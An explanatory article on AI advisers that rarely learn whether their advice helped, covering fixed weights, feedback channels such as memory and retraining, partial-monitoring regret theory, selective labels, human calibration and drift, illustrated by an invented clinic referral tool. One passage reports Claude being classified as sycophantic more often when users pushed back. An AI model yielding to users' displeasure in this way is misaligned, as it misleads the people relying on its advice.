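# AI advisers that cannot learn whether their advice helped: drift, feedback, and the risks of adding it

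## What a deployed adviser can learn from, and what it usually never sees

An AI adviser gives a person a recommendation or an estimate and leaves the decision to them. Examples include a chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor about a headache and a clinical risk score, which is a formula that turns a patient's age, symptoms and test results into a probability of disease. A program that acts for itself often receives the result, as bidding software does after an auction. An adviser's part ends when the person reads the answer, and usually nobody reports back what happened next.

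Many people now take advice of this kind. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to its chatbot each week. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) describes a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for some health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, someone asked what to do in their own life. Of those, 27% concerned health and 26% work.

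In an invented example, a local clinic uses an AI adviser for hospital referrals. A nurse enters the patient's details, and the adviser returns the probability $p$ that the patient has a serious illness. It recommends referral if $p$ is at least 30%, and the doctor and patient then decide. The 30% threshold reflects a judgement about harms. If sending a healthy patient to hospital does harm $C$, and keeping a seriously ill one at home does harm $L$, then referral does less expected harm when $pL > (1-p)C$, or equivalently when $p > C/(C+L)$. A 30% threshold therefore implies that a missed illness is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless referral.

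### Training, release and fixed weights

Both kinds of adviser run on weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. A simple risk score may have a dozen, one for each item on the form. It multiplies each answer $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

Training means choosing the weights. For the referral adviser, the developer collects past patients' records and eventual diagnoses, and a program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit those diagnoses as closely as they can. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of weights. Developers first adjust them so that the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers. The risk score is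 therefore fitted to real diagnoses, though other people's decisions influenced them. A language model's training may include no data on the results of its own advice.

A system's weights normally stop changing once it is deployed and people start using it for real. One reason is that the evidence about its safety concerns one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), discussing a compressed language model, lists the benchmark report, security review, integration tests and outside sign-off that a released model gathers, all of which refer to specific stored values. If those values change, the evidence, strictly speaking, describes a different model.

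A model with fixed weights can still give different answers, because its answers also depend on the prompt, the text that the model receives. In the notation of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$ stands for the answers that a model with original weights $\theta_0$ gives to a question $x$. To make the model use a new fact $f$, a developer can train the fact in, which produces new weights $\theta_1$, and then ask the question alone, or keep the original weights and put the fact next to the question, written $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid f \oplus x)$. The paper's experiment trains in twenty facts one after another and checks whether the earlier ones remain usable, since each update alters weights that previous updates also altered. A fact in the prompt does not have that problem, but someone has to supply it every time.

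### Four ways back in

A feedback channel is any route by which information about past advice changes later advice. The shortest is the conversation itself. If a user asks about a rash and later returns to the same chat to say it has spread, the model has received an outcome signal, meaning information about what happened after the advice, and can use it in its next answer. The information stays in that chat unless something copies it out. OpenAI lets authorised staff read consumer chats for limited purposes, including user support, legal matters and (unless the user has opted out) improving its models, so a person may occasionally see it too.

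Most of the feedback that arrives this way is probably reaction to the advice itself, since people can argue with an answer long before they can try it. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of those on other subjects. An automatic classifier marked Claude as sycophantic (too ready to agree) in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The data are observational, and conversations with pushback may differ in other ways, but they suggest that a user's displeasure can change the advice within minutes, before anyone could know whether the advice was right.

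Some chatbots also have a memory, made up of notes about a user that the software saves outside the weights and adds to later prompts. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved details, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through old chats and updates the notes, so that a planned July trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The company lists tests of whether the model carries context forward, respects preferences and stays current, but none of whether earlier advice worked. A user who mentions that the cardiologist found nothing may well get better advice next time, but the note doesn't help anyone else with the same symptoms. Users can read and correct a summary of their notes, though the summary may omit some.

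Medical records are probably the most reliable evidence of outcomes available to any consumer product. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect theirs, so the assistant that suggested a lab test can, with permission, see the result. But OpenAI does not create memories directly from connected records, and it does not train its foundation models on those records or on conversations that use them. There are good privacy reasons for these limits, but they mean that the best evidence about the advice is used only for that patient.

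The adviser's weights change when its developer trains it again. Under OpenAI's policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. A thumbs up or down is an approval signal, which records how the user reacted to the advice. Giving one can release the whole conversation for training even after an opt-out. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or from users of the API, the interface through which other firms build products on the model. If the referral adviser ran on a rented language model, the model's developer would ordinarily have no clinic data to train on.

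Developers mostly supplement this with somebody's judgement of the text. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic built artificial scenarios from the ways people push back, had the model write two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. On a stress test, the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice fell by half from one model to the next, though the company cannot say how much of the drop the new data caused. OpenAI works with physicians who write realistic health scenarios and scoring guides. According to *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, more than 260 doctors reviewed over 600,000 answers in two years, and nobody has published data on what happened to the patients. A doctor who reads an answer can catch a dangerous omission that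 a grateful user would miss, but cannot tell from the text whether the patient was ill.

Faster ways to update a deployed model's weights are appearing. Inc. Russia describes a start-up, Trajectory, whose customers connect a freely downloadable model to their own product, collect data on how well it performs and retrain it automatically. Such a model learns from outcomes only if the customer's measure of performance includes them. A lawyer keeping a suggested clause, for example, doesn't show that the clause will hold up in court. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers Google research on a scheduled offline phase in which a model moves what it picked up in use into its weights. Google has not put that into a product.

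The remaining way to use feedback is for people to change what surrounds the model's weights. Without any retraining, a company can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and a clinic can move its referral threshold. These changes depend on what staff happen to notice, such as a complaint or a memorable missed case, and the model's developer may never hear of it. Suppose the clinic lowers its threshold to 20% after a bad miss. It is now treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a needless referral, perhaps without meaning to. More patients go to hospital, but the adviser's estimates stay the same, so a patient wrongly given 12% still gets 12%. Software can also make some of these changes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) whose weights stay frozen while added instructions and stored notes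 preserve what they learn from feedback during use.

### Who holds the signal

Saying that an adviser "gets no feedback" can mean that the system lacks it or that the people who build or run the system do, and one can have feedback without the other. If a user reports in a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on, that a new diet made things worse, the system has a signal that its developer lacks. A clinic that checks last year's referrals against hospital diagnoses knows a good deal about its adviser's errors, but the adviser keeps producing the same probabilities until somebody changes it.

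The second situation is much safer, because people who hold outcome data and run a frozen system can find a mistake, correct it and test the correction before any patient meets it. A system that adapts to signals nobody examines can change its advice without anyone checking the change. If neither the people nor the system has the signal, errors continue. Large developers seem closer to this last situation than one might expect. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. In April 2026 Anthropic began a survey that asks people how they think AI is changing their work, and it has named follow-up interviews with people who received guidance as a promising next step.

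### Liked, followed, helped

The feedback developers get may measure whether the user liked the advice, whether the user followed it, or whether it helped. The Pew survey measures whether users liked it. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% call it somewhat helpful, but these are users' impressions, and few users can have checked the information against a diagnosis. Whether the advice helped is harder to measure, because that depends on how much better things went than they would have gone without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened to any single person without the advice.

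*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) measured ratings, advice-following and well-being separately. The researchers, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave 2,302 people in Britain a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Eight groups discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Participants rated the conversation straight afterwards. Two to three weeks later, they reported whether they had followed the advice and answered well-being questionnaires.

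About 76% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. Their well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's just after the chat, and there was no difference by the follow-up. How much people valued the advice did not predict very well whether they followed it, and it added nothing detectable to the prediction once the analysis accounted for how firmly they intended to follow it. Giving the model personal details, which is roughly what a memory feature does, raised the rate of following from 73.6% to 77.7%, but well-being was still no higher than after a chat about hobbies.

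People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, so a developer with only follow-up surveys from its own users would have concluded that the advice worked. But in the hobby group, people who followed suggestions improved by at least as much. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better. A developer could also wrongly conclude that its advice did harm. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 young Americans in which recent users of chatbots for mental health support were 2.2 times as likely as others to have significant symptoms of depression. Presumably many of them turned to the chatbot because of their symptoms.

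The British trial is limited because participants reported their own behaviour, each had only one conversation, and general well-being is a crude measure of the effect of career advice. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how either would have fared without talking to one.

### What the referral adviser would need to know

To improve, the referral adviser or the people who maintain it would need to know four things about each patient: the probability the adviser gave, whether the patient went to hospital, whether the patient was seriously ill, and what would have happened without the recommendation. The clinic's software records the probability, but the doctor's decision may be in a separate note. If the patient goes to hospital, the diagnosis comes back days or weeks later in a letter to the doctor, and nobody has a reason to enter it into the adviser. If the patient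 goes home, there may be no diagnosis. The record also doesn't show whether the recommendation changed the doctor's decision, because it is the same whether the adviser persuaded the doctor to refer the patient or the doctor would have done so anyway.

Two patients each get an estimate of 22% and go home. One recovers within a week. The other arrives eleven days later at an emergency department in another town, seriously ill. The adviser's records of the two cases remain identical. Even a full report on both would not show that 22% was wrong, because a probability can be checked only over many cases. If the adviser is calibrated, about 22 of every hundred patients given 22% will turn out to be ill. Suppose a new infection starts to circulate in the district, and 35 in a hundred patients with these same symptoms and test results are now ill. Under the clinic's own rule, all patients with these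 symptoms and results should go to hospital, but the adviser still returns 22% and they go home.

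## What can be learned when outcomes are hidden or only partly seen

Which mistakes a learner can correct depends on the information it receives after each decision, so a cleverer learner in the referral adviser's place would not necessarily do better. Computer scientists call the study of this dependence partial monitoring, and they have worked it out completely for simple decisions.

### Losses, signals and regret

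Partial monitoring treats a series of decisions as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, a learner chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. A loss matrix, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, gives the loss for every combination. A signal matrix of the same shape gives the signal the learner then receives. The learner knows both matrices from the start, but learns about the outcome and its own loss only through the signal.

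At the clinic, each patient is a round. The arithmetic is simplest if every mistake costs 1, whichever kind it is:

| Loss | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0 | 1 |
| Home | 1 | 0 |

Total loss is a poor measure of a learner, since some groups of patients are harder to judge than others. The theory uses regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight:

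$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t, x_t) \;-\; \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a, x_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action in round $t$, $x_t$ is the outcome, and $\ell$ is the entry in the loss matrix. Minimax regret is the regret of the best possible strategy on the sequence of outcomes that is worst for it. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per patient shrinks towards zero, so the learner is in effect learning. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the average does not shrink, and later patients get advice no better than the first patient got.

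Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, proved that in almost every game with two outcomes, minimax regret grows at one of only four rates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes.

| Class | Minimax regret grows like | With 100 times as many patients, regret is | At the clinic |
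|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | still 0 | One action is never worse than the other |
| Easy | $T^{1/2}$ | 10 times as large | Diagnoses come back for referred patients |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | about 22 times as large | Diagnoses come back only after a paid phone call |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 100 times as large | Nothing comes back |

### When nothing comes back

Suppose referral is right for 60% of a group, and an adviser that receives no signals always says "home". Over 1,000 patients it makes 600 errors, while always referring would have made 400. The difference, its regret, is 200, and it grows to 2,000 after 10,000 patients. The adviser's records would look the same if "home" had been right every time.

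A better strategy does not solve this. Both actions return the same blank signal whether the patient is ill or well, so an adviser's records are the same in a district where 60% of the group are ill as in one where 40% are. Any strategy, including a random one, will therefore recommend referral for the same share of patients, $q$, in both districts. Regret per 1,000 patients is then $200(1-q)$ in the first district and $200q$ in the second. These always add up to 200, so regret is at least 100 per 1,000 in at least one district, however long the adviser runs. Tossing a coin for every patient achieves this minimum, with a regret of exactly 100 in each district. If everybody is ill in one district and nobody is ill in the other, the minimum rises to 500 per 1,000.

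By contrast, if the hospital reported a diagnosis for every patient, a known randomised method would keep expected regret below $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$ for any sequence of patients, where $N$ is the number of actions. For two actions and 1,000 patients, this bound is about 19 errors.

Lattimore and Szepesvári's general condition expresses the same point algebraically. A learner needs to find out only the difference between the losses of the actions it is choosing between, not the loss of each. It can do so if numbers can be assigned to each action's signals so that, for every outcome, the numbers for the signals the actions would return add up to that difference. At the clinic, the loss of referring minus the loss of staying home is −1 for an ill patient and +1 for a well one. If no signal varies with the patient's health, the numbers add up to the same total in both cases, so they cannot match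 both differences. This holds even if "refer" always returns a tick and "home" always returns a cross, since neither mark depends on whether the patient was ill. The learner needs another action, or another source, whose signal does depend on it.

### Diagnoses for referred patients only

Most clinics are better off than this, because they eventually get hospital letters about the patients they refer. Theorists call this kind of problem, where only one choice reveals the outcome, apple tasting. In Antos and colleagues' version, an orchard can taste an apple, which shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable, or sell it untasted and never find out. Tasting a good apple or selling a rotten one counts as a loss of 1. Referring a patient corresponds to tasting an apple.

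Under these conditions, an adviser can go on wrongly sending patients home for much longer than it can go on wrongly referring them. If it refers a group in which only 10% are ill, the letters that accumulate show the error, but if it sends home a group in which 40% are ill, no letters arrive. An adviser might, for example, refer the first five patients of a new kind and, if all five turn out to be well, send all later ones home. If the true rate of illness is 40%, well above the clinic's 30% threshold, all five will be well with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%, and the adviser will then never receive the letters that could correct it.

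The only remedy within the game is to refer some patients whom the current estimate would send home. Antos and colleagues showed that this makes the game easy in the technical sense, with regret growing like $T^{1/2}$. Roughly, this is because each exploratory referral adds little regret when the two actions are nearly equal. If one action is better by $\Delta$ per patient, the learner needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ diagnoses to detect the difference, and each adds about $\Delta$ to the regret, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. A tiny $\Delta$ makes the search long, but then choosing wrongly for all $T$ patients adds only $\Delta T$. The worst case is a $\Delta$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, where both totals are about $\sqrt{T}$.

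Real advisers also distinguish between patients by their symptoms. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied learners that receive a description of each case before acting. They proved that even when one of the rules available to the learner is perfect, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ cases may stay constant, grow like $T^{1/2}$ or grow like $T$. If the learner saw every outcome, the number could only stay constant or grow like $T$.

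A small example shows where the extra $T^{1/2}$ comes from. Suppose exactly one combination of symptoms always means serious illness and every other combination is harmless, but nobody knows which one is dangerous. If the adviser got a report on every patient, it could say "home" until the first ill patient appeared, and it would make only one mistake. If it gets letters only about the patients it refers, it learns nothing when it says "home". To find the dangerous combination, it could refer every hundredth patient with each combination. Over 10,000 patients, it would make at most 100 needless referrals and miss at most 99 ill patients before testing the dangerous combination. No strategy does much better in the worst case.

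Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it takes the cases. For some problems, the number of mistakes then grows at most logarithmically with the number of cases, $T$, but for others it still grows as about $T^{1/2}$ or linearly.

Splitting patients into smaller groups increases total regret. If 10,000 patients form one group, regret is on the order of $\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 100. If they form 100 unrelated groups of 100, each group contributes about 10, for a total of about 1,000. A chatbot that answers questions about rashes, leases and divorces has many groups, and it gets no reports of outcomes for most of them.

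The mathematics weighs the harm of a needless referral against the benefits to later patients, but those benefits don't go to the person sent to hospital for the sake of information. This is one reason a clinic may prefer to learn by randomly withholding advice in cases where doctors would decide sensibly without it.

### Paying to find out

Suppose instead that the hospital sends no letters, but the clinic can pay someone to telephone a patient a month later and ask what happened. The call costs $c$ on top of whatever the advice cost. Sending a patient home and calling is therefore always worse, by $c$, than just sending the patient home. Someone who already knew the illness rate would never call, so the call is purely an expense on information. (If the caller finds a patient getting worse and sends them to hospital, the call is partly treatment, and the sums change.)

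This puts the clinic in the hard class whenever a call costs more than zero. Making $N$ calls costs $cN$ and lets the clinic estimate the illness rate to within roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. An error of that size, repeated over $T$ patients, can add about $T/\sqrt{N}$ to the loss. The total is smallest when $N$ is on the order of $T^{2/3}$. For 1,000 patients that suggests something like 100 calls, and for a million patients something like 10,000, so the share of patients who need a call falls from a tenth to a hundredth. Antos and colleagues describe an equivalent problem, an email filter that can ask the user for the correct label at a cost of 1. For a time it was the only game proved to be this hard.

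The loss from gathering information matters more when the action that gathers it can replace the guess. Lattimore and Szepesvári's example is a spam filter with three possible answers: "spam", "not spam" and "don't know". A wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has none, but neither reveals whether the email was spam. "Don't know" has a loss of $c$ and does reveal it. If $c$ is above 1/2, minimax regret grows like $T^{2/3}$. If $c$ is above zero but no more than 1/2, it grows like $T^{1/2}$. If $c$ is zero, the filter can answer "don't know" every time and have no regret.

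The dividing line is 1/2 because that is the average penalty for guessing about an email that is equally likely to be spam or not. When "don't know" carries a smaller penalty, it is the best answer for doubtful emails even if the filter has nothing left to learn, so the filter gets information just by giving the best answer. When the penalty is larger, the filter would say "don't know" only to learn. At exactly 1/2, "don't know" ties with guessing and never beats it. Antos and colleagues had to exclude ties of this kind from their theorem, but Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof shows that this case still belongs in the easy class.

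The clinic's equivalent of "don't know" is a same-day test that settles the diagnosis before anyone decides. Whether the test is worth ordering depends on how the clinic weighs mistakes. Its 30% threshold implies losses in the ratio of 0.7 for a missed illness to 0.3 for a needless referral. The decision is most doubtful for patients with a 30% chance of illness, for whom either recommendation has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. If the test costs less than 0.21 on this scale, or 70% of the harm of a needless referral, it is worth ordering for some patients' own care, and the clinic also learns from the results. A more expensive test puts the clinic back in the hard class. A clinic that wants its adviser to improve therefore gains more from a cheap test before the decision than from an equally cheap phone call afterwards.

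### What the recorded cases leave out

People also use recorded outcomes to judge an adviser, for instance when they choose between two versions of it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a difficulty with this. A label, or recorded outcome, exists only where somebody made a particular decision, and the cases with labels are not a random sample. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant on bail. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lending and hiring have the same structure, because a bank finds out about repayment only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out about performance only if it hires.

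Suppose doctors at the clinic refer 200 of 1,000 patients, and 140 of the 200 turn out to be ill. Of the 800 they send home, 40 are ill, but nobody records this. A useless adviser that says "refer" for every patient is right in 140 of the 200 recorded cases, or 70%. Over all 1,000 patients it is right 180 times, or 18%. An equally useless adviser that always says "home" is right in 30% of the recorded cases and 82% of all cases. A developer who compared the two using the clinic's records would rank them in the wrong order.

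It is harder to tell whether an adviser's estimates are wrong when the doctor knows something the adviser does not. Suppose the adviser gives a group of patients a 20% chance of being ill, the doctor refers some of them anyway, and 35% of those referred turn out to be ill. The adviser's estimates may be too low. Or they may be right for the group as a whole, and the doctor picked out the patients who looked grey and short of breath, which the form does not record. In the second case, raising the estimate to 35% would make the adviser overestimate the risk for the others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two assumptions under which the recorded cases do determine an algorithm's true performance. Among patients with the same recorded details, whether an outcome is recorded must not depend on what it was, and every kind of patient must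 have some chance of having their outcome recorded. The doctor in this example violates the first assumption by choosing patients based on signs the form does not record, and a rule that always sends patients with low scores home violates the second.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction that does not need these assumptions. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The evaluator takes the defendants released by the most lenient judge and uses the algorithm to pick the riskiest of them for detention until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The evaluator then compares how often the remaining defendants fail to appear in court with how often the stricter judge's released defendants do. The method works if the judges get similar cases. It cannot assess the algorithm on defendants whom even the most lenient judge kept in jail.

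D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers made, the company could check the model's decision against the repayment record. When the model would have made a loan that the officers refused, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, the clinic's records can show whether the adviser would have been wrong to keep patients at home when doctors referred them, but not whether it would have been right to refer patients whom doctors kept at home.

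D'Amour's article explains work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts limits on the part of the comparison that can't be observed. Suppose the doctors sent home 5% of all the clinic's patients whom the adviser would have referred. In each of these cases, either the doctor or the adviser made a mistake, and nobody knows which. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the adviser's error rate and the doctors' could be anywhere in a range 10 percentage points wide. More records of the same kind won't narrow that range. Pooling the records of two groups of doctors who work in different ways can narrow it somewhat. Ben-Michael and colleagues' limits are tighter than those based on the single most lenient decision-maker.

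The gap in outcome data is worst when the adviser informs the same judgement that determines whose outcome is seen. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns predictions of neurological recovery. If doctors expect no recovery and stop treatment, nobody sees whether the patient would have recovered. The study uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, which may be the best substitute available, but the experts have not seen the outcome either.

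### When an adviser can do without feedback

The classification describes the worst case, which many advisers will not face. For a group in which 60% are ill, a couple of dozen diagnoses will usually show that the illness rate is above the clinic's 30% threshold. The $T^{1/2}$ and $T^{2/3}$ rates apply to groups whose illness rate is near the threshold and to difficult sequences of patients.

The argument from the two districts also works if patients arrive at random, so an adviser that receives no feedback still has linear regret, provided both districts are possible. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) gives an example in which the learner receives a blank signal whatever it does, and its regret is zero or linear depending only on which states of the world it can rule out beforehand. If the clinic has good grounds to think that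 between 45% and 80% of a group are ill, referral is the better action across the whole range, so an adviser that refers everyone in the group has no regret and needs no feedback.

An adviser with fixed weights is in this position wherever training has put its estimate on the right side of the threshold and the true rate stays there. Its probability can be some way off without changing the recommendation. The error can still mislead a patient who dreads hospital and would only go at 60%, if the adviser returns 45% and the truth is 80%. The new infection raises the true rate from 22% to 35%, which crosses the threshold. Under the clinic's weights for missed illnesses and unnecessary referrals, keeping 1,000 such patients at home now gives a weighted loss of $350 \times 0.7 = 245$, and referring them would give $650 \times 0.3 = 195$. The regret of 50 is equivalent to about 71 missed illnesses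 per 1,000 patients, and it continues for as long as the infection does.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee good advice, because regret only compares the adviser with one fixed action. Suppose a group's symptoms always mean illness in winter and never in summer, and equal numbers of people come in each season. Any fixed action is wrong half the time, so an adviser that is also wrong half the time has zero regret.

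Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful for advice. The first is that the learner knows how its signals relate to outcomes. This is reasonable for a hospital diagnosis, but nobody has figures for how often a thumbs-up follows good medical advice and how often it follows bad advice. The second, made in the standard version, is that the learner's choices do not affect outcomes. Advice can change the outcome it predicts, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this effect with missing labels in one model.

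### Human experts and feedback

People also make judgements without always finding out how they turned out, and psychologists have studied the results for decades. Kahneman and Klein held opposing views before writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements are flawed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and his field included research on nurses who could tell that a premature baby had an infection before a blood test showed it. To their surprise, the two mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment contains regularities that predict what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with "rapid and unequivocal" feedback, to learn them. Nurses and fire commanders often work under both conditions, but forecasters of long-term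 political events work under neither.

Many professionals get good feedback on one part of their work and almost none on another. Kahneman and Klein's examples include psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who may learn quickly whether a short-term judgement was right but get "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term ones. Confidence earned on short-term judgements tends to carry over to long-term ones. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would get typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them himself.

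An expert's sense of certainty cannot replace feedback. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein advise anyone judging an expert to ignore confidence and look at the environment and the expert's history of learning in it. The same advice seems sound for judging an AI adviser that states probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

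Weather forecasters are the standard example of what good feedback can do. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed records of American rain forecasts from 1967 and 1968. In more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.03. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) also found forecasters' probabilities reliable. Most other people in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 98% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time.

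In partial monitoring terms, a weather forecaster has full information, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather and everyone can see within a day or so whether it rained. Forecasters' record doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, because they also have training, long practice at stating probabilities, and a subject that physics makes fairly predictable. An earlier group in Salt Lake City, with the same daily feedback, overstated the chance of rain across most of the probability range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that these forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella for nothing.

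Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. In a 1958 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and stated their confidence. Fourteen of them saw how their confidence compared with their accuracy after each of five sessions, and by the last session the average mismatch had fallen by 48%. For six people who saw only a tally of their own answers, it rose by 36%, though both groups were small. In a 1962 study, students who received this kind of training while classifying psychiatric patients lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%, closer to their accuracy, which stayed at 68%. Doctors seem to need at least to learn how often they are wrong. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) reports that physicians at an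 outpatient clinic overestimated the probability of pneumonia, although they were sensitive to which symptoms predicted it better than others.

Studies of human judgement also provide the best case for an adviser that never learns. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. In a 1970 experiment, Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from personality tests, and built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgements. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the formulas. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case.

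A fixed adviser that gets no feedback can thus beat people who have more information and years of experience. But Kahneman and Klein would replace judgement with a formula only where there is a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of success, and little likelihood that conditions will change in ways that make the formula obsolete. They add that people should keep monitoring both the formula's performance and its environment, and they warn that operators tend to grow less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

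## How calibration goes stale, and what can be noticed without outcomes

The clinic's 30% threshold works only as long as events the adviser rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The adviser's weights stay the same while the world changes, so the clinic can start sending the wrong people to hospital even though its rule hasn't changed.

### Measuring calibration

Write $x$ for what the form records about a patient, $f(x)$ for the adviser's estimate, and $y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is seriously ill and 0 if not. The adviser is calibrated if, for every value of $p$,

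$$P(y = 1 \mid f(x) = p) = p$$

To check this, someone groups past cases by the adviser's estimate and counts how many in each group were ill, which produces a reliability table. Suppose the referral adviser gives only four different estimates, and 800 of the 4,000 patients in its training data (20%) were ill.

| Adviser's estimate | Patients | Ill | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,400 | 120 | 5% |
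| 20% | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80% |

This adviser is perfectly calibrated. When the estimates and the observed shares disagree, the expected calibration error (ECE) measures by how much. It is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of patients $n_g$ in each group $g$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{estimate}_g - \text{observed share}_g\,\bigr|$$

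Real advisers return many different values, so an evaluator has to group them into ranges, and the calibration estimate depends somewhat on the grouping. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, for example, puts the same number of cases in every group so that groups with few cases don't add noise.

An ECE of zero doesn't make an adviser useful. If it gave all 4,000 patients 20%, its ECE would also be zero, but the doctor would have no help in choosing whom to refer. The Brier score catches this. It is the average squared difference between estimate and outcome:

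$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and an adviser needs estimates that are both calibrated and well spread out to score low. An adviser that always answers 50% scores 0.25. At this clinic, one that gives everyone 20% scores 0.16, and the adviser in the table scores 0.10.

Medical researchers usually also report how well a model ranks patients. The standard measure is the AUC, or c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The adviser in the table scores 0.85. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates. If a programming error halved all of them, the AUC would still be 0.85, but the 400 patients who used to get 50% would get 25% and go home, though half of them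 are ill.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift in the cases seen means the clinic gets a different mix of patients, but the risk for any given set of answers on the form stays the same. This could happen if a retirement home opened nearby. Drift in the base rate means illness becomes more or less common, but ill patients and well patients each show the same symptoms as before. Drift in the link between evidence and outcome is any other change in the risk for a given set of answers. An infection that mimics one pattern of symptoms causes this kind of drift, and so does a laboratory's switch to a more sensitive test, because the same result then means something different.

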